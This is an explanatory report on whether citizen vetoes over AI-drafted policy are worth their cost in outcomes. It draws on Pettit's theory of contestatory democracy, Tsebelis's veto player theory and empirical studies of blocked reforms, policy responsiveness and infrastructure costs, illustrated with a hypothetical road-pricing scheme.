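# Citizen vetoes over AI-drafted policy and what they cost in outcomes

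## What is a citizen veto over AI-drafted policy, and what could it cost?

A citizen veto is the power of voters to reject a drafted policy without writing a replacement. Voters in Switzerland, Italy and some American states already hold some version of this power over laws their legislators pass. This report examines citizen vetoes over policies drafted by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Officials give the system a goal, the system writes a policy to reach it, and voters accept or reject the policy. If they reject it, another policy applies, usually the one already in force.

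A citizen veto is attractive because AI does the laborious drafting while the people who must live under the policy make the final decision. It also has less obvious drawbacks, since voters can reject a good policy as easily as a bad one, and their veto affects what the drafters propose and how long everyone waits for it.

An AI system working for the transport department of a congested city might draft a road-pricing scheme in which drivers pay €5 to enter the centre at rush hour and the money pays for more buses. The *proposer* is the AI together with the officials who run it. The officials are included because they choose the goal, supply the data and decide whether a draft goes to the voters at all. The *status quo* is the policy in force when the proposal appears, which here is free entry to the centre. A *veto player* is any person or body that must agree before the status quo can change.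 The elected council may be one, and the citizen veto makes the voters another. Only a policy that every veto player prefers to the status quo can pass, and political scientists call the set of such policies the *winset*.

The *reversion point* is the policy that applies after a rejection. In the simple case it is the status quo, so the city keeps free driving. But suppose the city already charges a flat €2 toll under a bylaw that lapses in December. A "No" to the new scheme then leaves the city with no toll. A resident who prefers the flat toll to the new scheme, and the new scheme to free driving, should therefore vote "Yes". Whoever sets the lapse date has a good deal of influence over that vote.

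### Authors and editors

In the conference paper *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher in the republican tradition, develops the idea that citizens might control policy by rejecting it while others write it. He says the paper stays close to his chapter *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), from a volume edited by Ian Shapiro and Stephen Macedo.

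Pettit distinguishes two mistakes a government can make. It can overlook a policy that the public's shared reasons support (a false negative), or it can adopt a policy that serves only a faction and pass it off as the common interest (a false positive). Elections guard mainly against false negatives, since parties compete to find policies worth having. To guard against false positives, people also need a way to challenge particular decisions. Pettit calls this ability to contest and reject policy *editorial power*, as distinct from the authorial role people have when they vote in elections.

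Pettit compares voters with a veto to a newspaper editor. An editor sometimes rejects or rewrites a piece. More often she lets it through, but she still shares responsibility for it because she could have stopped it. Pettit calls this virtual control. Writers who know her taste also adjust their copy before she sees it, which he calls inhibitory control. Counting only the proposals rejected in referendums would therefore badly understate voters' influence, just as counting only rejected articles would understate the editor's.

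Pettit wants citizens to be both authors and editors of policy. If a city has an AI draft policy and gives residents only a veto, the residents still act as editors, but the AI does the writing. How much authorship they retain depends on whether they also elect the officials who instruct the AI.

A popular veto might count as a form of editorial power, but Pettit writes about vetoes mostly as history. He draws on the historian Polybius's account of the Roman republic, in which the consuls ran the government but had to persuade the tribunes, who spoke for the common people, not to use their veto. He also cites James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican who wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. Harrington's plan is the closest parallel in Pettit's sources to voters accepting or rejecting an AI's drafts.

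For modern states, Pettit proposes other ways to contest policy. His editors go to courts, administrative tribunals, human rights commissions and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against government). They also work through public opinion, the parliamentary opposition and campaign groups. Cohen and Suzor (2024) read him the same way in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, which applies his idea to the oversight of AI companies. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argues that each citizen should have individual influence and relies on individual contestation to provide it.

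A popular veto differs from this in who can use it and what they must show. In the road-pricing city, night-shift cleaners with no bus at five in the morning could challenge the charge before a tribunal. They would have to argue that it treats them unfairly, and an impartial body would decide. They would probably lose a citywide vote because they are few. A majority of drivers, however, could vote down a scheme that no tribunal would fault, without giving a reason. A popular veto therefore gives a majority much more power than a tribunal challenge does, but it is close to useless to a small minority.

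The contrast with courts has limits. *Compared to What?* (2015), an article on judicial review and democratic theory, treats review by judges as one of many potential veto points in a modern democracy. A judge can stop the road charge as surely as voters can, but only on legal grounds and in a case that someone brings to her.

Pettit argues against government by referendum. His main argument is about what happens when a majority answers several connected questions one at a time, not about voters' ignorance. Here is his example, adapted to the road-pricing city, with three residents who each hold consistent views.

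| | Expand the buses? | If the buses expand, bring in the charge? | Bring in the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Yes | No | No |
| Resident B | No | Yes | No |
| Resident C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority wants the buses, agrees that they require the charge, but rejects the charge. A parliament can notice this inconsistency and reconsider its answers, but an electorate of millions has no practical way to do so. Pettit thinks that when a government's decisions follow no consistent reasons, its critics have no reasoning to challenge. He concludes that the people should act mainly through representatives, with only occasional referendums.

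Pettit's argument is against voters writing policy, so it is unclear how far it applies to a veto. A single vote on a finished scheme, with buses and charge together, avoids the trap in the table, but separate votes on its parts do not. He doesn't oppose all popular votes. In *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024), he suggests that citizen-initiated referendums, protected from lobbies, could give people control over the constitutional framework. But citing him in favour of a popular veto over ordinary policy goes beyond what he argues.

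The same paper addresses this report's central worry, that a system with many veto points ends in gridlock. Pettit concedes much of this for the United States, where either chamber of Congress, a split inside a majority party, or the president can stall a bill. He contrasts it with Australia, where the prime minister needs the continuing support of a majority in the lower house and the government usually settles its standoffs with the Senate. He argues that moderate dispersal of power need not bring gridlock, though radical dispersal may. He offers parts of the explanation tentatively and says that they need empirical checking. The Australian example should worry a designer of citizen vetoes, because the standoffs end through negotiation and voters cannot propose a compromise on a ballot paper.

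### How a veto loses value and how it adds it

Suppose the road-pricing scheme would leave the city's residents €10 million a year better off, after subtracting the charges they pay from the value of shorter journeys and cleaner air. (These figures are invented.) If the voters reject it, they cast a *false veto*, which is a veto of a proposal that would have made citizens better off. Residents then lose €10 million a year until the city adopts something as good. This is *blocking*, the most visible way a veto loses value.

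*Delay* causes losses even when voters approve the scheme. If it has to wait two years for the next polling day, €20 million of benefit is lost.

*Dilution* is harder to spot because the official record shows a success. The officials fear defeat, so they tell the AI to exempt every car registered in the city. The voters approve the weakened scheme, which brings benefits of €4 million a year instead of the €10 million the original would have brought. This is an example of Pettit's inhibitory control, which can also do good. The same fear might lead the officials to add an early bus for the night-shift cleaners, which would improve the scheme. Only changes that lower the scheme's value count as dilution.

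A veto adds value only by stopping bad proposals. If the AI's traffic model overstates how many people the buses can carry, and the scheme would leave residents €15 million a year worse off, rejecting it is a *correct veto*. A proposal can also be bad because officials who want revenue gave the AI the wrong goal, even if the AI served that goal very well.

The *outcome cost* of a veto is the value lost through false vetoes, delay and dilution, minus the harm that correct vetoes prevent. It can be negative. If the city loses €30 million over ten years to false vetoes, delay and dilution, but correct vetoes prevent €40 million of harm, the outcome cost is minus €10 million, which means the city is €10 million better off with the veto.

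These definitions have two problems. First, "better off" refers to citizens taken together. A road charge might help bus passengers a great deal and cost each driver a little. If most voters drive, they could all vote sensibly in their own interest and still produce a false veto. People who object to adding up gains and losses in this way will object to the whole measure, with some reason. Second, a good scheme that voters reject has no effects to measure, so false vetoes are much easier to overlook than bad schemes that pass, which leave angry residents and a record of their effects.

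### What governments have done so far

On 14 April 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, and it created a Regulatory Intelligence Office in the cabinet to oversee the work, the law firm Akin Gump reported in *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The plan includes a database that links legislation to court judgments and data on government services, so that the system can track the effects of laws and recommend changes. Middle East AI News, in *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, reported a forecast that the plan would cut the time lawmaking takes by up to 70 percent. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) describes a cycle in which the AI recommends periodic updates under human oversight. In January 2026, the government took a white paper on the subject to the World Economic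 Forum in Davos, describing a future in which laws are no longer static documents. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if that happens.

Human oversight of a drafting system differs from a popular vote on what it drafts. Some experiments bring citizens and AI together, but at an earlier stage. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* describes four workshops that Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) ran in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024. Participants deliberated with the help of a purpose-built AI platform but had no draft law to veto. The organisers built in interruptions to slow people down and make them question the system.

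No country has yet given its citizens a veto over AI-drafted policy, so evidence on how one could worsen outcomes has to come mainly from legislatures with many veto players and from referendums on laws that people wrote. That evidence may not fully apply. Voters cannot trade one clause for another as legislators can. Referendum voters also often know which party or group supports a measure, and it is uncertain how they would respond to one drafted by AI. If drafting takes 70 percent less time and a referendum takes as long as before, the wait for the vote also becomes a larger share of the total time.

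### Why a cost would not settle the matter

Even if the evidence showed that a citizen veto makes policy somewhat worse, citizens should not necessarily give it up, because they may value the power for its own sake. Pettit gives one reason why they might in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), where he considers three things that could justify a state's power over its citizens: the benefits it delivers, the expertise and virtue of the people who run it, and the control citizens have over it. He argues that only control will do, since even a generous and well-run state can hold its citizens at the mercy of its will. His chapter is about states and their personnel, but the argument applies with little change to an AI that drafts excellent policy. The AI's excellence would supply the benefits and the expertise, but it would not give citizens control. Pettit's *The what, the why and the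 how of democracy* (2025) likewise defines democracy by the aim of giving ordinary people power.

Someone who thinks that only good results justify a government would drop the veto as soon as it turned out to make outcomes worse. On Pettit's view, a city could reasonably keep a veto that it knew cost €3 million a year. But his theory requires citizens to share control equally, and a vote on every scheme is only one way to arrange that. Elections, tribunals and a right of appeal are others, and if they give citizens enough control for less money, the €3 million is a reason to prefer them.

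## How does one more veto shrink the room for change?

A new veto can block almost every policy that could otherwise have passed, or none of them, depending on its holder's position. The political scientist George Tsebelis explained why in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He compared all political systems by who has to agree before a policy can change and how far apart those players are, whereas earlier scholars had compared systems in pairs, such as presidential with parliamentary or one chamber with two. By his count, a policy change needs the agreement of parliament in Greece, and of the House, the Senate and the president in the United States. He later expanded the theory in his book *Veto Players* (2002).

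### What each player will accept

In the road-pricing city, the possible charges lie on a line, with free entry (the status quo) at 0 and the €5 charge at 1. Each player has an *ideal point*, the policy it likes best, and prefers whichever policy is closer to that point. A player whose ideal is *x* therefore accepts any charge between 0 and 2*x*. It is indifferent between free entry and a charge at 2*x* because both are equally far from its ideal.

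The proposer's ideal is 1, a €5 charge, so it prefers anything between 0 and 2, meaning any charge below €10, to free entry. It counts as a veto player because no draft reaches the voters without its consent. If nobody else had a veto, it would adopt the €5 charge.

Now suppose the voters get a veto, and the median citizen, who has half the voters on either side, would like a charge of €1.50, at 0.3 on the line. This citizen accepts only charges between 0 and 0.6. The proposer accepts all of these too, so the winset, which is the overlap between what the two accept, is the same range. Charges below €3 can pass, but the €5 scheme cannot. The table shows how much the winset depends on the citizen's position.

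| Median citizen's ideal | Citizen accepts | Winset with the proposer at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (a €1.50 charge) | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| −0.1 (a 50-cent reward for driving in) | −0.2 to 0 | Empty |
| 1.5 (a €7.50 charge) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2, as before |

An empty winset means gridlock. The proposer wants to move up from free entry and the citizen wants to move down, so they can't agree on any change. The citizens in the first two rows differ by only €2 in the charge they prefer, but one accepts a modest scheme while the other blocks any change.

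In its pure form, the theory assumes that the players know each other's ideal points. Officials facing a median citizen at 0.3 would propose a charge just under €3, and officials facing one at −0.1 would propose nothing. Voters would never reject a proposal, and any loss from the veto would come from schemes that were diluted or never drafted. Real proposers, however, misjudge the public. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, the French president who lost a referendum in 1969.

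### Number, distance and dimensions

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Any policy that four players prefer to the status quo is also one that the first three prefer, so the fourth can remove policies from the set but not add any. Tsebelis concludes that policy stability, the difficulty of changing the status quo, rises or stays the same as the number of veto players grows.

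The distance between two veto players matters because a status quo that lies between them cannot be changed. With the proposer at 1 and the citizen at 0.3, any existing charge between €1.50 and €5 is stuck, because the citizen would object to raising it and the proposer to lowering it. If the citizen's ideal is −0.1 instead, the length of the stuck range grows from 0.7 to 1.1. Ganghof and Schulze (2015), in *Vetospieler und Institutionen*, a German handbook chapter, note that a longer range is more likely to contain the status quo. They call this a rough, second-best estimate, for use when nobody knows where the status quo lies. Someone designing a citizen veto for decades of future proposals doesn't know where the status quo will lie for each one.

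When the status quo is known, Tsebelis measures stability by the size of the winset, the set of policies that can beat the status quo. If the winset is large, at least one policy in it will probably also satisfy other constraints, such as a budget limit. If it is small, only small changes can pass, and the players may not think them worth the trouble.

Most policies have more than one part. In Tsebelis's example, a legislature sets a defence budget and a social security budget. If each budget has its own axis on a graph, the policies that a player likes exactly as much as the status quo form a circle around the player's ideal point. This circle is the player's *indifference curve*. The player prefers every policy inside it to the status quo, and the winset is the area where all the veto players' circles overlap.

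Adding a second dimension to the decision can end a gridlock. The citizen who would like to pay drivers 50 cents would veto any charge proposed on its own. But suppose the city also decides how far to expand its buses, from 0 (no expansion) to 1 (the full plan), and she wants the full plan. Her ideal is then (−0.1, 1), and its distance from the status quo at (0, 0) is √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005. If the city offers the full bus plan, she will accept any charge up to about 0.905, or roughly €4.50.

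That figure holds only if she cares as much about the full bus plan as about a €5 charge. If she gave buses half that weight, her limit would fall to about €2. Tsebelis assumes equal weights throughout and rules out side payments between players. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), the political scientist Steffen Ganghof argues that the theory would support almost no general conclusions without these assumptions, because even many veto players could agree easily if they cared about different things.

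### When a new veto changes nothing

Suppose the city council already has a veto and its ideal is 0.2, a €1 charge. It accepts anything up to 0.4, so only charges below €2 can pass even without a citizen veto. The median citizen at 0.3 would accept all of those charges, so adding a citizen veto rules out none of them. In Tsebelis's terms, the other players *absorb* this citizen.

His absorption rule holds for any status quo. On a line, a veto player whose ideal point lies between those of two others never changes the winset. With more dimensions, the same is true of a player whose ideal point lies inside the shape made by joining up the other players' ideal points. If such a player could change the winset, there would be some policy X that every other player prefers to the status quo and the new player does not. A line halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the path between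 them, would then have all the other players' ideal points on X's side and the new player's on the line or beyond it. That would put the new player's ideal point outside the shape, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The citizen at 1.5 in the table also removes nothing, but only because entry is currently free. If the city already charged €6, the proposer would want to cut the charge to €5, and this citizen would block the cut.

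Tsebelis illustrates the rule with France, where the president must sign government ordinances but cannot veto laws passed by parliament. A president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority does not change what can pass. When the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws.

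A citizen veto therefore neither blocks further changes nor protects anyone when the median voter sits between the city's other veto players. It matters when officeholders are all on one side of the voters. Simon Hug (2009), in *Some Thoughts about Referendums, Representative Democracy and Separation of Powers*, observes that supporters and opponents of referendums both assume such a gap but explain it differently. Supporters think that politicians, once elected, start to care more about keeping office and extending their powers. Opponents think that voters would agree with their representatives if they knew as much. Many of the proposals that a citizen veto removes deserved to fail if the supporters are right, but many of the vetoes are false vetoes if the opponents are right. The winset is the same in both cases, so its size alone cannot show whether the city is better off.

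Voters' preferences can fall outside the range covered by even a large group of veto players. After the European Union (EU) grew to 25 members in 2004, all 25 governments agreed on a reform text that Koenig and Finke (2007) describe as modest, keeping as many provisions of the previous treaty as it changed. French and Dutch voters then rejected it. Either these two electorates wanted something that none of the governments did, or many people were voting on issues other than the treaty.

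### A million voters as one

So far, a single median citizen has represented the whole electorate. This is exact if policies lie on a line and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal. If the median citizen prefers a proposal to the status quo, so does everyone on one side of her, and together they make a majority.

With two or more dimensions there is usually no such person. Tsebelis uses an approximation from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Take every line that has a majority of voters on each side, counting voters on the line as part of both sides. The smallest circle that touches all these lines is called the *yolk*. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is at distance *d* from the status quo, every policy that can win a majority lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. The radius usually shrinks as the number of voters with distinct positions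 grows. For an electorate of millions, Tsebelis treats it as close to zero, so the voters behave almost like one person at the centre.

A small body is more flexible than a large electorate, because different majorities can form inside it and some will accept a change that its central member would reject. Tsebelis uses this to explain why small changes to American health care were possible after Bill Clinton's ambitious plan had failed. If the House and Senate had each been a single person, nothing could have passed. A large electorate has hardly any of this flexibility, so on this theory a popular veto is somewhat more rigid than a veto held by a divided council with the same central position.

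The median voter need not be typical. If 51 percent of residents want to pay drivers 50 cents and 49 percent want to charge them €7.50, the median is at −0.1 and nothing can pass. If the two shares swap, the median moves to 1.5 and voters remove nothing from the proposer's list. In a divided city, how much change the veto blocks could depend on which side found it easier to vote that day.

### Who calls the vote and who words the question

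*Veto Players and Referendums Around the World* (Hug and Tsebelis, 2002) extends veto player theory to popular votes. A referendum makes the voters an additional veto player. Whether they join the existing players or replace some of them depends largely on who can trigger a vote and who writes the question.

If a scheme in the city needs approval from both the council, at 0.2, and the voters, at 0.3, the limit is €2, the same as with the council alone. But if the mayor, who is on the proposer's side, can take a scheme straight to the voters, the council loses its veto and the limit rises to €3, even though the voters' opinions haven't changed. Tsebelis argues that a player with this power can overrule the normal legislative process, often just by threatening to call a vote.

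Hug takes a list of four types of referendum from Dennis Mueller, a public choice economist. The last column shows how the theory applies to the city.

| Type | Who triggers the vote | Who writes the policy | Effect on the other veto players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the constitution | Nobody; it is automatic | The usual drafters | Voters join them |
| Called by the government | The government | The government | Voters may replace them |
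| Citizen-initiated veto | Citizens | The usual drafters | Voters join them if someone triggers a vote |
| Citizen initiative | Citizens | Citizens | Voters may replace them |

A citizen veto over AI-drafted policy could be automatic or, like Switzerland's optional referendum, initiated by citizens. In a study of how special interests use the Swiss referendum, Leemann describes it as allowing every citizen to attempt to veto a new law. If officials could choose which drafts went to the voters, the veto would be closer to a referendum called by the government, which Mueller thought open to abuse, especially in two-party systems.

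Hug points out that letting citizens trigger a vote gives officials a reason to strike deals with whoever can force one. If a drivers' association could easily collect the signatures, officials might exempt its members from a policy in return for its agreement not to petition. The association would then hold the veto in practice, and the median citizen would never get to vote on the policy.

The wording matters even when a vote is certain. Voters at 0.3 accept everything up to 0.6, and a proposer that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose a charge near the top of that range. In a citizen initiative, groups compete to pose the question. Tsebelis expects the outcome to approach the centre of the electorate if the successful groups are close to it. He worries about rules that allow paid signature collectors, because wealthy groups with extreme aims could then buy a place on the ballot.

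### Stability is only as good as the status quo

Policy stability is not a fault in itself. Tsebelis writes that people who like the status quo will like stability and those who dislike it will want change. He calls this a tautology and is surprised how often people ignore it. In the city, the veto that blocks a good road charge today could also stop a later government from abolishing one.

How much protection a citizen veto gives depends on where policy has settled. Suppose power alternates between officials who want the €5 charge and officials who want to pay drivers €1. Without a citizen veto, policy swings by €6 at each change of government. With a veto held by a median citizen at 0.3, who accepts whatever is closer to €1.50, policy swings between just under €3 and just above free entry. Only a charge of exactly €1.50 would be safe from change. Residents and firms that have to plan ahead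 might value the smaller swings even if they disliked both policies.

Tsebelis adds that people need to be able to act when circumstances change for the worse or when something harmful will happen by default. He thinks "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo", which brings his idea close to the reversion point. A veto over repairing a failing bridge is riskier than a veto over building a new one, because the failing bridge will keep deteriorating while people argue.

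Veto institutions are hard to design because they last longer than the problems they were built for. Tsebelis warns against trying to get both stability and rapid change from the same set of veto players. One of his solutions is to use different rules for different subjects, as the United States does by leaving monetary policy to an independent agency instead of requiring three veto players to agree. A city could give voters a veto over road charges but not over emergency flood defences. It would then have to decide who sorts proposals into the two groups, and whoever did this would have considerable power.

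### Can anyone find the ideal points?

All these results take the players' ideal points as given. Ganghof has two main doubts about this that matter for a citizen veto. One concerns how players act on their ideal points. In the basic theory, a player accepts any gain, however small, that outweighs the burden of making the change. Ganghof argues that an opposition party might refuse a small gain because helping the government would lose it votes. He measures this with a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept, divided by the distance between that point and the status quo. The basic theory sets the ratio at 1. If the citizen at 0.3 had a ratio of 0.6, she would accept only charges between 0.12 and 0.48, and the limit would fall from €3 to €2.40.

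Voters do not run for office, so this reasoning applies to them only indirectly, through the parties that campaign in referendums. In *Government Status and Legislative Behaviour*, Ganghof and Bräuninger model opposition parties as the least accommodating. If opposition parties behave the same way in a referendum campaign, they may urge a "No" vote on schemes their own supporters would mildly prefer.

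Ganghof's other doubt is more serious. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so researchers tend to infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. If voters reject a €2 charge, an analyst can always keep the theory by concluding that the median citizen wanted less than €1. Ganghof doubts that anyone could falsify the theory this way, because researchers will blame their measurements when a prediction fails. He suggests treating it as a coherent framework for thinking about vetoes, which affects how far anyone should trust statistical tests of it.

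Ganghof also distinguishes the outcomes people want from the policies they support to achieve them. After the United States cut its tax rates on companies and high earners in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof attributes this to a change in finance ministers' beliefs about what high rates would do. The city's residents could change their minds in the same way. Someone who wants quick, cheap journeys may oppose any charge until a trial shows that the buses can cope, and then support €1.50. If she is the median citizen, the winset grows from nothing to charges of up to €3, although neither the veto nor what she ultimately wants has changed.

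Defenders of the theory reply that researchers should measure parties' positions better. König, Luig and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Policy Positions of Veto Players in Parliamentary Democracies*, agree that tests need accurate estimates, and they criticize most studies for giving parties positions that hardly vary with time or context. They use bills and election manifestos to estimate positions more closely.

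Ganghof and Schulze describe a central bank council whose five members must agree unanimously on an interest rate. A researcher who questioned them during the coffee break just before the vote could predict the result perfectly, provided that nobody lied. But she would learn little except that people with a veto use it to get what they want, and she still couldn't explain how they came to want it.

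This objection is strong against the theory as an explanation of politics, but weaker against its use in forecasting. City officials with a finished draft would find a coffee-break poll useful even if it explained very little. The poll would help much less in deciding whether the city should have a citizen veto for the next twenty years, because residents cannot yet have settled opinions on schemes that no one has drafted.

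## How much change do vetoes block in practice?

Vetoes do block change, but how much they block depends on who holds them and whether anyone can get around them.

### Divided governments in Western Europe

Tsebelis tested his theory on 75 labour laws from 15 West European countries and found less change where the parties in government stood further apart. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) tested it on about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy from 13 countries between roughly 1985 and 2005. Its coders read more than 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, and counted every measure separately even when a government passed several together. For example, they counted one bill in Germany's Hartz labour reforms as two measures, a job subsidy for unemployed people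 aged 55 and over and weaker employment protection for the same group.

For each country and year, the researchers compared the number of reforms with the ideological distance between the government's leftmost and rightmost parties, which they estimated from election manifestos. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, for recessions and elections, and for how far each government stood from its predecessors. Across all governments, distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms, so the theory in its pure form failed the test. The best estimate was a third of a reform fewer per year for each unit of distance, with a margin of error from 1.4 fewer to 0.7 more.

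It did better for *minimal winning cabinets*, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left. Among these, moving from a very united government (the 5th percentile of distance) to a very divided one (the 95th) meant 5.6 fewer reforms a year, about 32 percent of the average of 17.7.

The difference makes sense because parties in a coalition larger than it needs to be can outvote one that objects, and a minority government has to find votes among opposition parties, which the researchers did not count as veto players. Other political scientists had already raised both points, and there were signs of the same pattern in Tsebelis's smaller data set, so the difference is probably not an accident of this sample.

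A citizen veto could resemble either kind of coalition party. If no road charge can take effect without a vote, the voters are like a party the government needs. If officials can rename a rejected charge a "parking fee" and impose it by decree, the voters' formal veto gives them little influence on policy.

Other forces mattered about as much as vetoes. In the same model, a recession brought 3.4 extra reforms a year, and a government whose views differed greatly from its predecessors' passed about 4.4 more than one whose views were similar. But the count does not measure the size of each reform, so a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit counts as much as a steep rise in income tax. If a divided coalition passed as many reforms as a united one but diluted each of them, the count would be the same for both.

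### Reforms that failed

Angelova and colleagues counted only reforms that governments made, but Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026), in *How Reform Happens*, also collected failures. Their data cover 3,590 attempts to change business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022, in six areas that include starting a business, paying taxes and employing workers. They recorded who proposed each change, whether it took effect and, if not, who stopped it. For example, President Macri's proposal to loosen Argentina's labour code led to street protests and failed to win a majority in parliament, so they recorded it as a failure stopped by the legislature.

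They wanted to settle a disagreement between two traditions in economics. Economists in the tradition of Ronald Coase expect worthwhile reforms to pass because the winners can compensate the losers. The other tradition follows Mancur Olson, who argued that stable societies accumulate interest groups able to block change, so rich countries become rigid.

Their model has room for both ideas. A reform brings society a net benefit *R* and leaves a number of losers, *L*. The reformer can compensate a share *q* of the losers, starting with those who lose least, but each euro of compensation costs 1 + θ euros because arranging it is wasteful. The reform must then pass *N* veto points. Each rejects it with probability φ(1 − *q*)*L*, where φ measures how strongly a veto point reacts to losers who get nothing. The chance of passing them all is therefore

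(1 − φ(1 − *q*)*L*)^*N*

Suppose φ*L* is 0.2 and the reformer compensates nobody. The reform has an 80 percent chance of passing one veto point but only a 51 percent chance of passing three. If the reformer compensates half the losers, the chance of passing all three rises to 73 percent. Compensating a share *q* of the losers reduces the net benefit by θ*q*²*RL*, and the reformer chooses the *q* that gives the highest expected benefit. If θ is below φ*N*/(2 + φ*NL*), compensation is cheap enough that the reformer pays every loser, and the reform passes no matter how many veto points it faces. In some cases, an extra veto point raises the chance of success because it prompts the reformer to compensate more people.

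Comparing how often countries attempt reforms with how often they succeed can help show whether need or ability drives reform. If need drives it, countries that attempt many reforms should fail more often, because they will try difficult ones, but each success should change a lot. If ability drives it, countries that attempt more reforms should also succeed more often, and in the data they do. The richer half of countries made 2,214 attempts, compared with 1,376 for the poorer half, and succeeded more often, although each of their reforms typically changed regulation less.

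| Type of reform | Success rate in richer countries | Success rate in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | 95% | 56% |
| Administrative | 79% | 43% |
| Legal | 80% | 54% |
| All | 84% | 51% |

Olson's prediction about rich countries therefore fits the evidence poorly, at least for business regulation. Djankov and his co-authors suspect that rich countries are better at compensating people who lose from reform, but they say their data cannot separate this from anything else that makes reform easier.

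The types of reform in the table face different numbers of vetoes. A legal reform needs an act of parliament. An administrative one may need only a ministerial decree or an order from the head of an agency. A technological one, such as letting firms file tax returns online, can usually go ahead under existing law. The paper takes the gap between 95 and 80 percent in rich countries as evidence that veto points matter.

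Vetoes probably don't explain the whole gap, because online tax filing differs from a new labour law in many other ways. Hardly anyone loses from online filing, and in the paper's model, having fewer losers raises the chance of success, just as having fewer veto points can. Among reforms with the same type of proposer and similar national income, the lead of technological reforms over legal ones shrinks to 4.4 percentage points. Administrative reforms do 8.7 points worse than legal ones, although they should face fewer vetoes.

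Tax administration suggests why. Finance ministries tend to propose simplifying tax payments, but an independent tax authority has to carry out the changes and can refuse. The executive branch blocked 115 of the 119 administrative tax reforms that failed. A count of formal veto players misses bodies like the tax authority. In the road-pricing city, the agency that has to install the cameras might stop a scheme that the council and the voters had approved.

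Comparing reforms within one subject gives better evidence. Judges and court officials proposed 271 changes to how courts enforce contracts, and 84 percent took effect. Governments proposed 255 changes in the same area, but only 39 percent took effect, mostly because the judiciary blocked the others. The judges may have chosen easier changes, but a 45-point gap is hard to explain without their veto.

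Even this data set misses much of the harm a veto could do. It counts a reform that succeeds on its fourth attempt as one success, so it does not record the delay. It also counts any reform that takes effect as a success, whatever it achieves, so it does not show whether the reform was weakened. It omits reforms that officials never announced because they expected to lose.

### Whether policy matches what people want

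More policy change does not help citizens if they oppose the changes. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, health care and education, with their estimates of public opinion in each American state. Policy responded strongly to opinion but matched the majority's view only half the time.

The two findings are compatible. If states adopted a policy only when 70 percent of residents supported it, more support would make adoption more likely, but policy would still contradict the majority in every state where support lay between 50 and 70 percent. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up with newer data, is consistent with this explanation. It confirms the deficit, with some improvement on seven health and immigration issues, and reports that states were more likely to move towards the majority when the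 majority was lopsided. On ten prominent issues, Matsusaka (2010) found that policy matched majority opinion 59 percent of the time, only nine points better than chance.

A citizen veto could stop unpopular policies but not introduce popular ones that are missing. Lax and Phillips's headline figure combines both kinds of mismatch between policy and public opinion.

Matsusaka (2024) offers closer evidence on citizen vetoes. He studied 32 laws in nine states where citizens had collected enough signatures to force a vote on repeal, and compared 4,094 votes by individual legislators with majority opinion in their districts. In the published version, Matsusaka (2025) reports that legislators voted with the majority 66 percent of the time. These laws may not be typical because citizens chose to challenge them, but the figure is within the range of other estimates. It suggests that a veto could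 often bring policy closer to majority opinion, though that would not necessarily make citizens better off.

### Projects that go ahead at a higher price

People who can obstruct a project may let it proceed once the government pays for changes they want. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, look for this effect in the American Interstate highways, using each state's annual spending from 1956 onwards and the miles it opened. In *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, they estimate that a new mile cost about $8.75 million until 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 prices.

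Wages and the price of materials barely rose over the period. Statistically, rising incomes and house prices account for about half of the cost increase. For part of the rest, Brooks and Liscow suggest *citizen voice*, the laws, court rulings and social movements that gave citizens more direct influence over government from the late 1960s. A 1970 law required environmental reviews for projects with significant federal funding, and a 1971 Supreme Court decision made it easier to sue government agencies. Growth in land-use lawsuits accounts for 38 percent of the cost increase in their detailed results, but about a quarter in their introduction. The explanations overlap, so lawsuits, incomes and house prices together account for 65 percent, less than the sum of their separate shares.

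Their example is Interstate 696, in the suburbs of Detroit. Michigan built one leg in the 1960s with little opposition. A later leg threatened to split a largely Jewish community, and activists fought it for decades with lawsuits and the new laws. In the final compromise, the state agreed to hire a rabbi as a consultant, sink the entire leg below ground level, build three 700-foot plazas over it, and add noise walls and footpaths. The leg opened in the 1980s at three times the cost of the earlier one.

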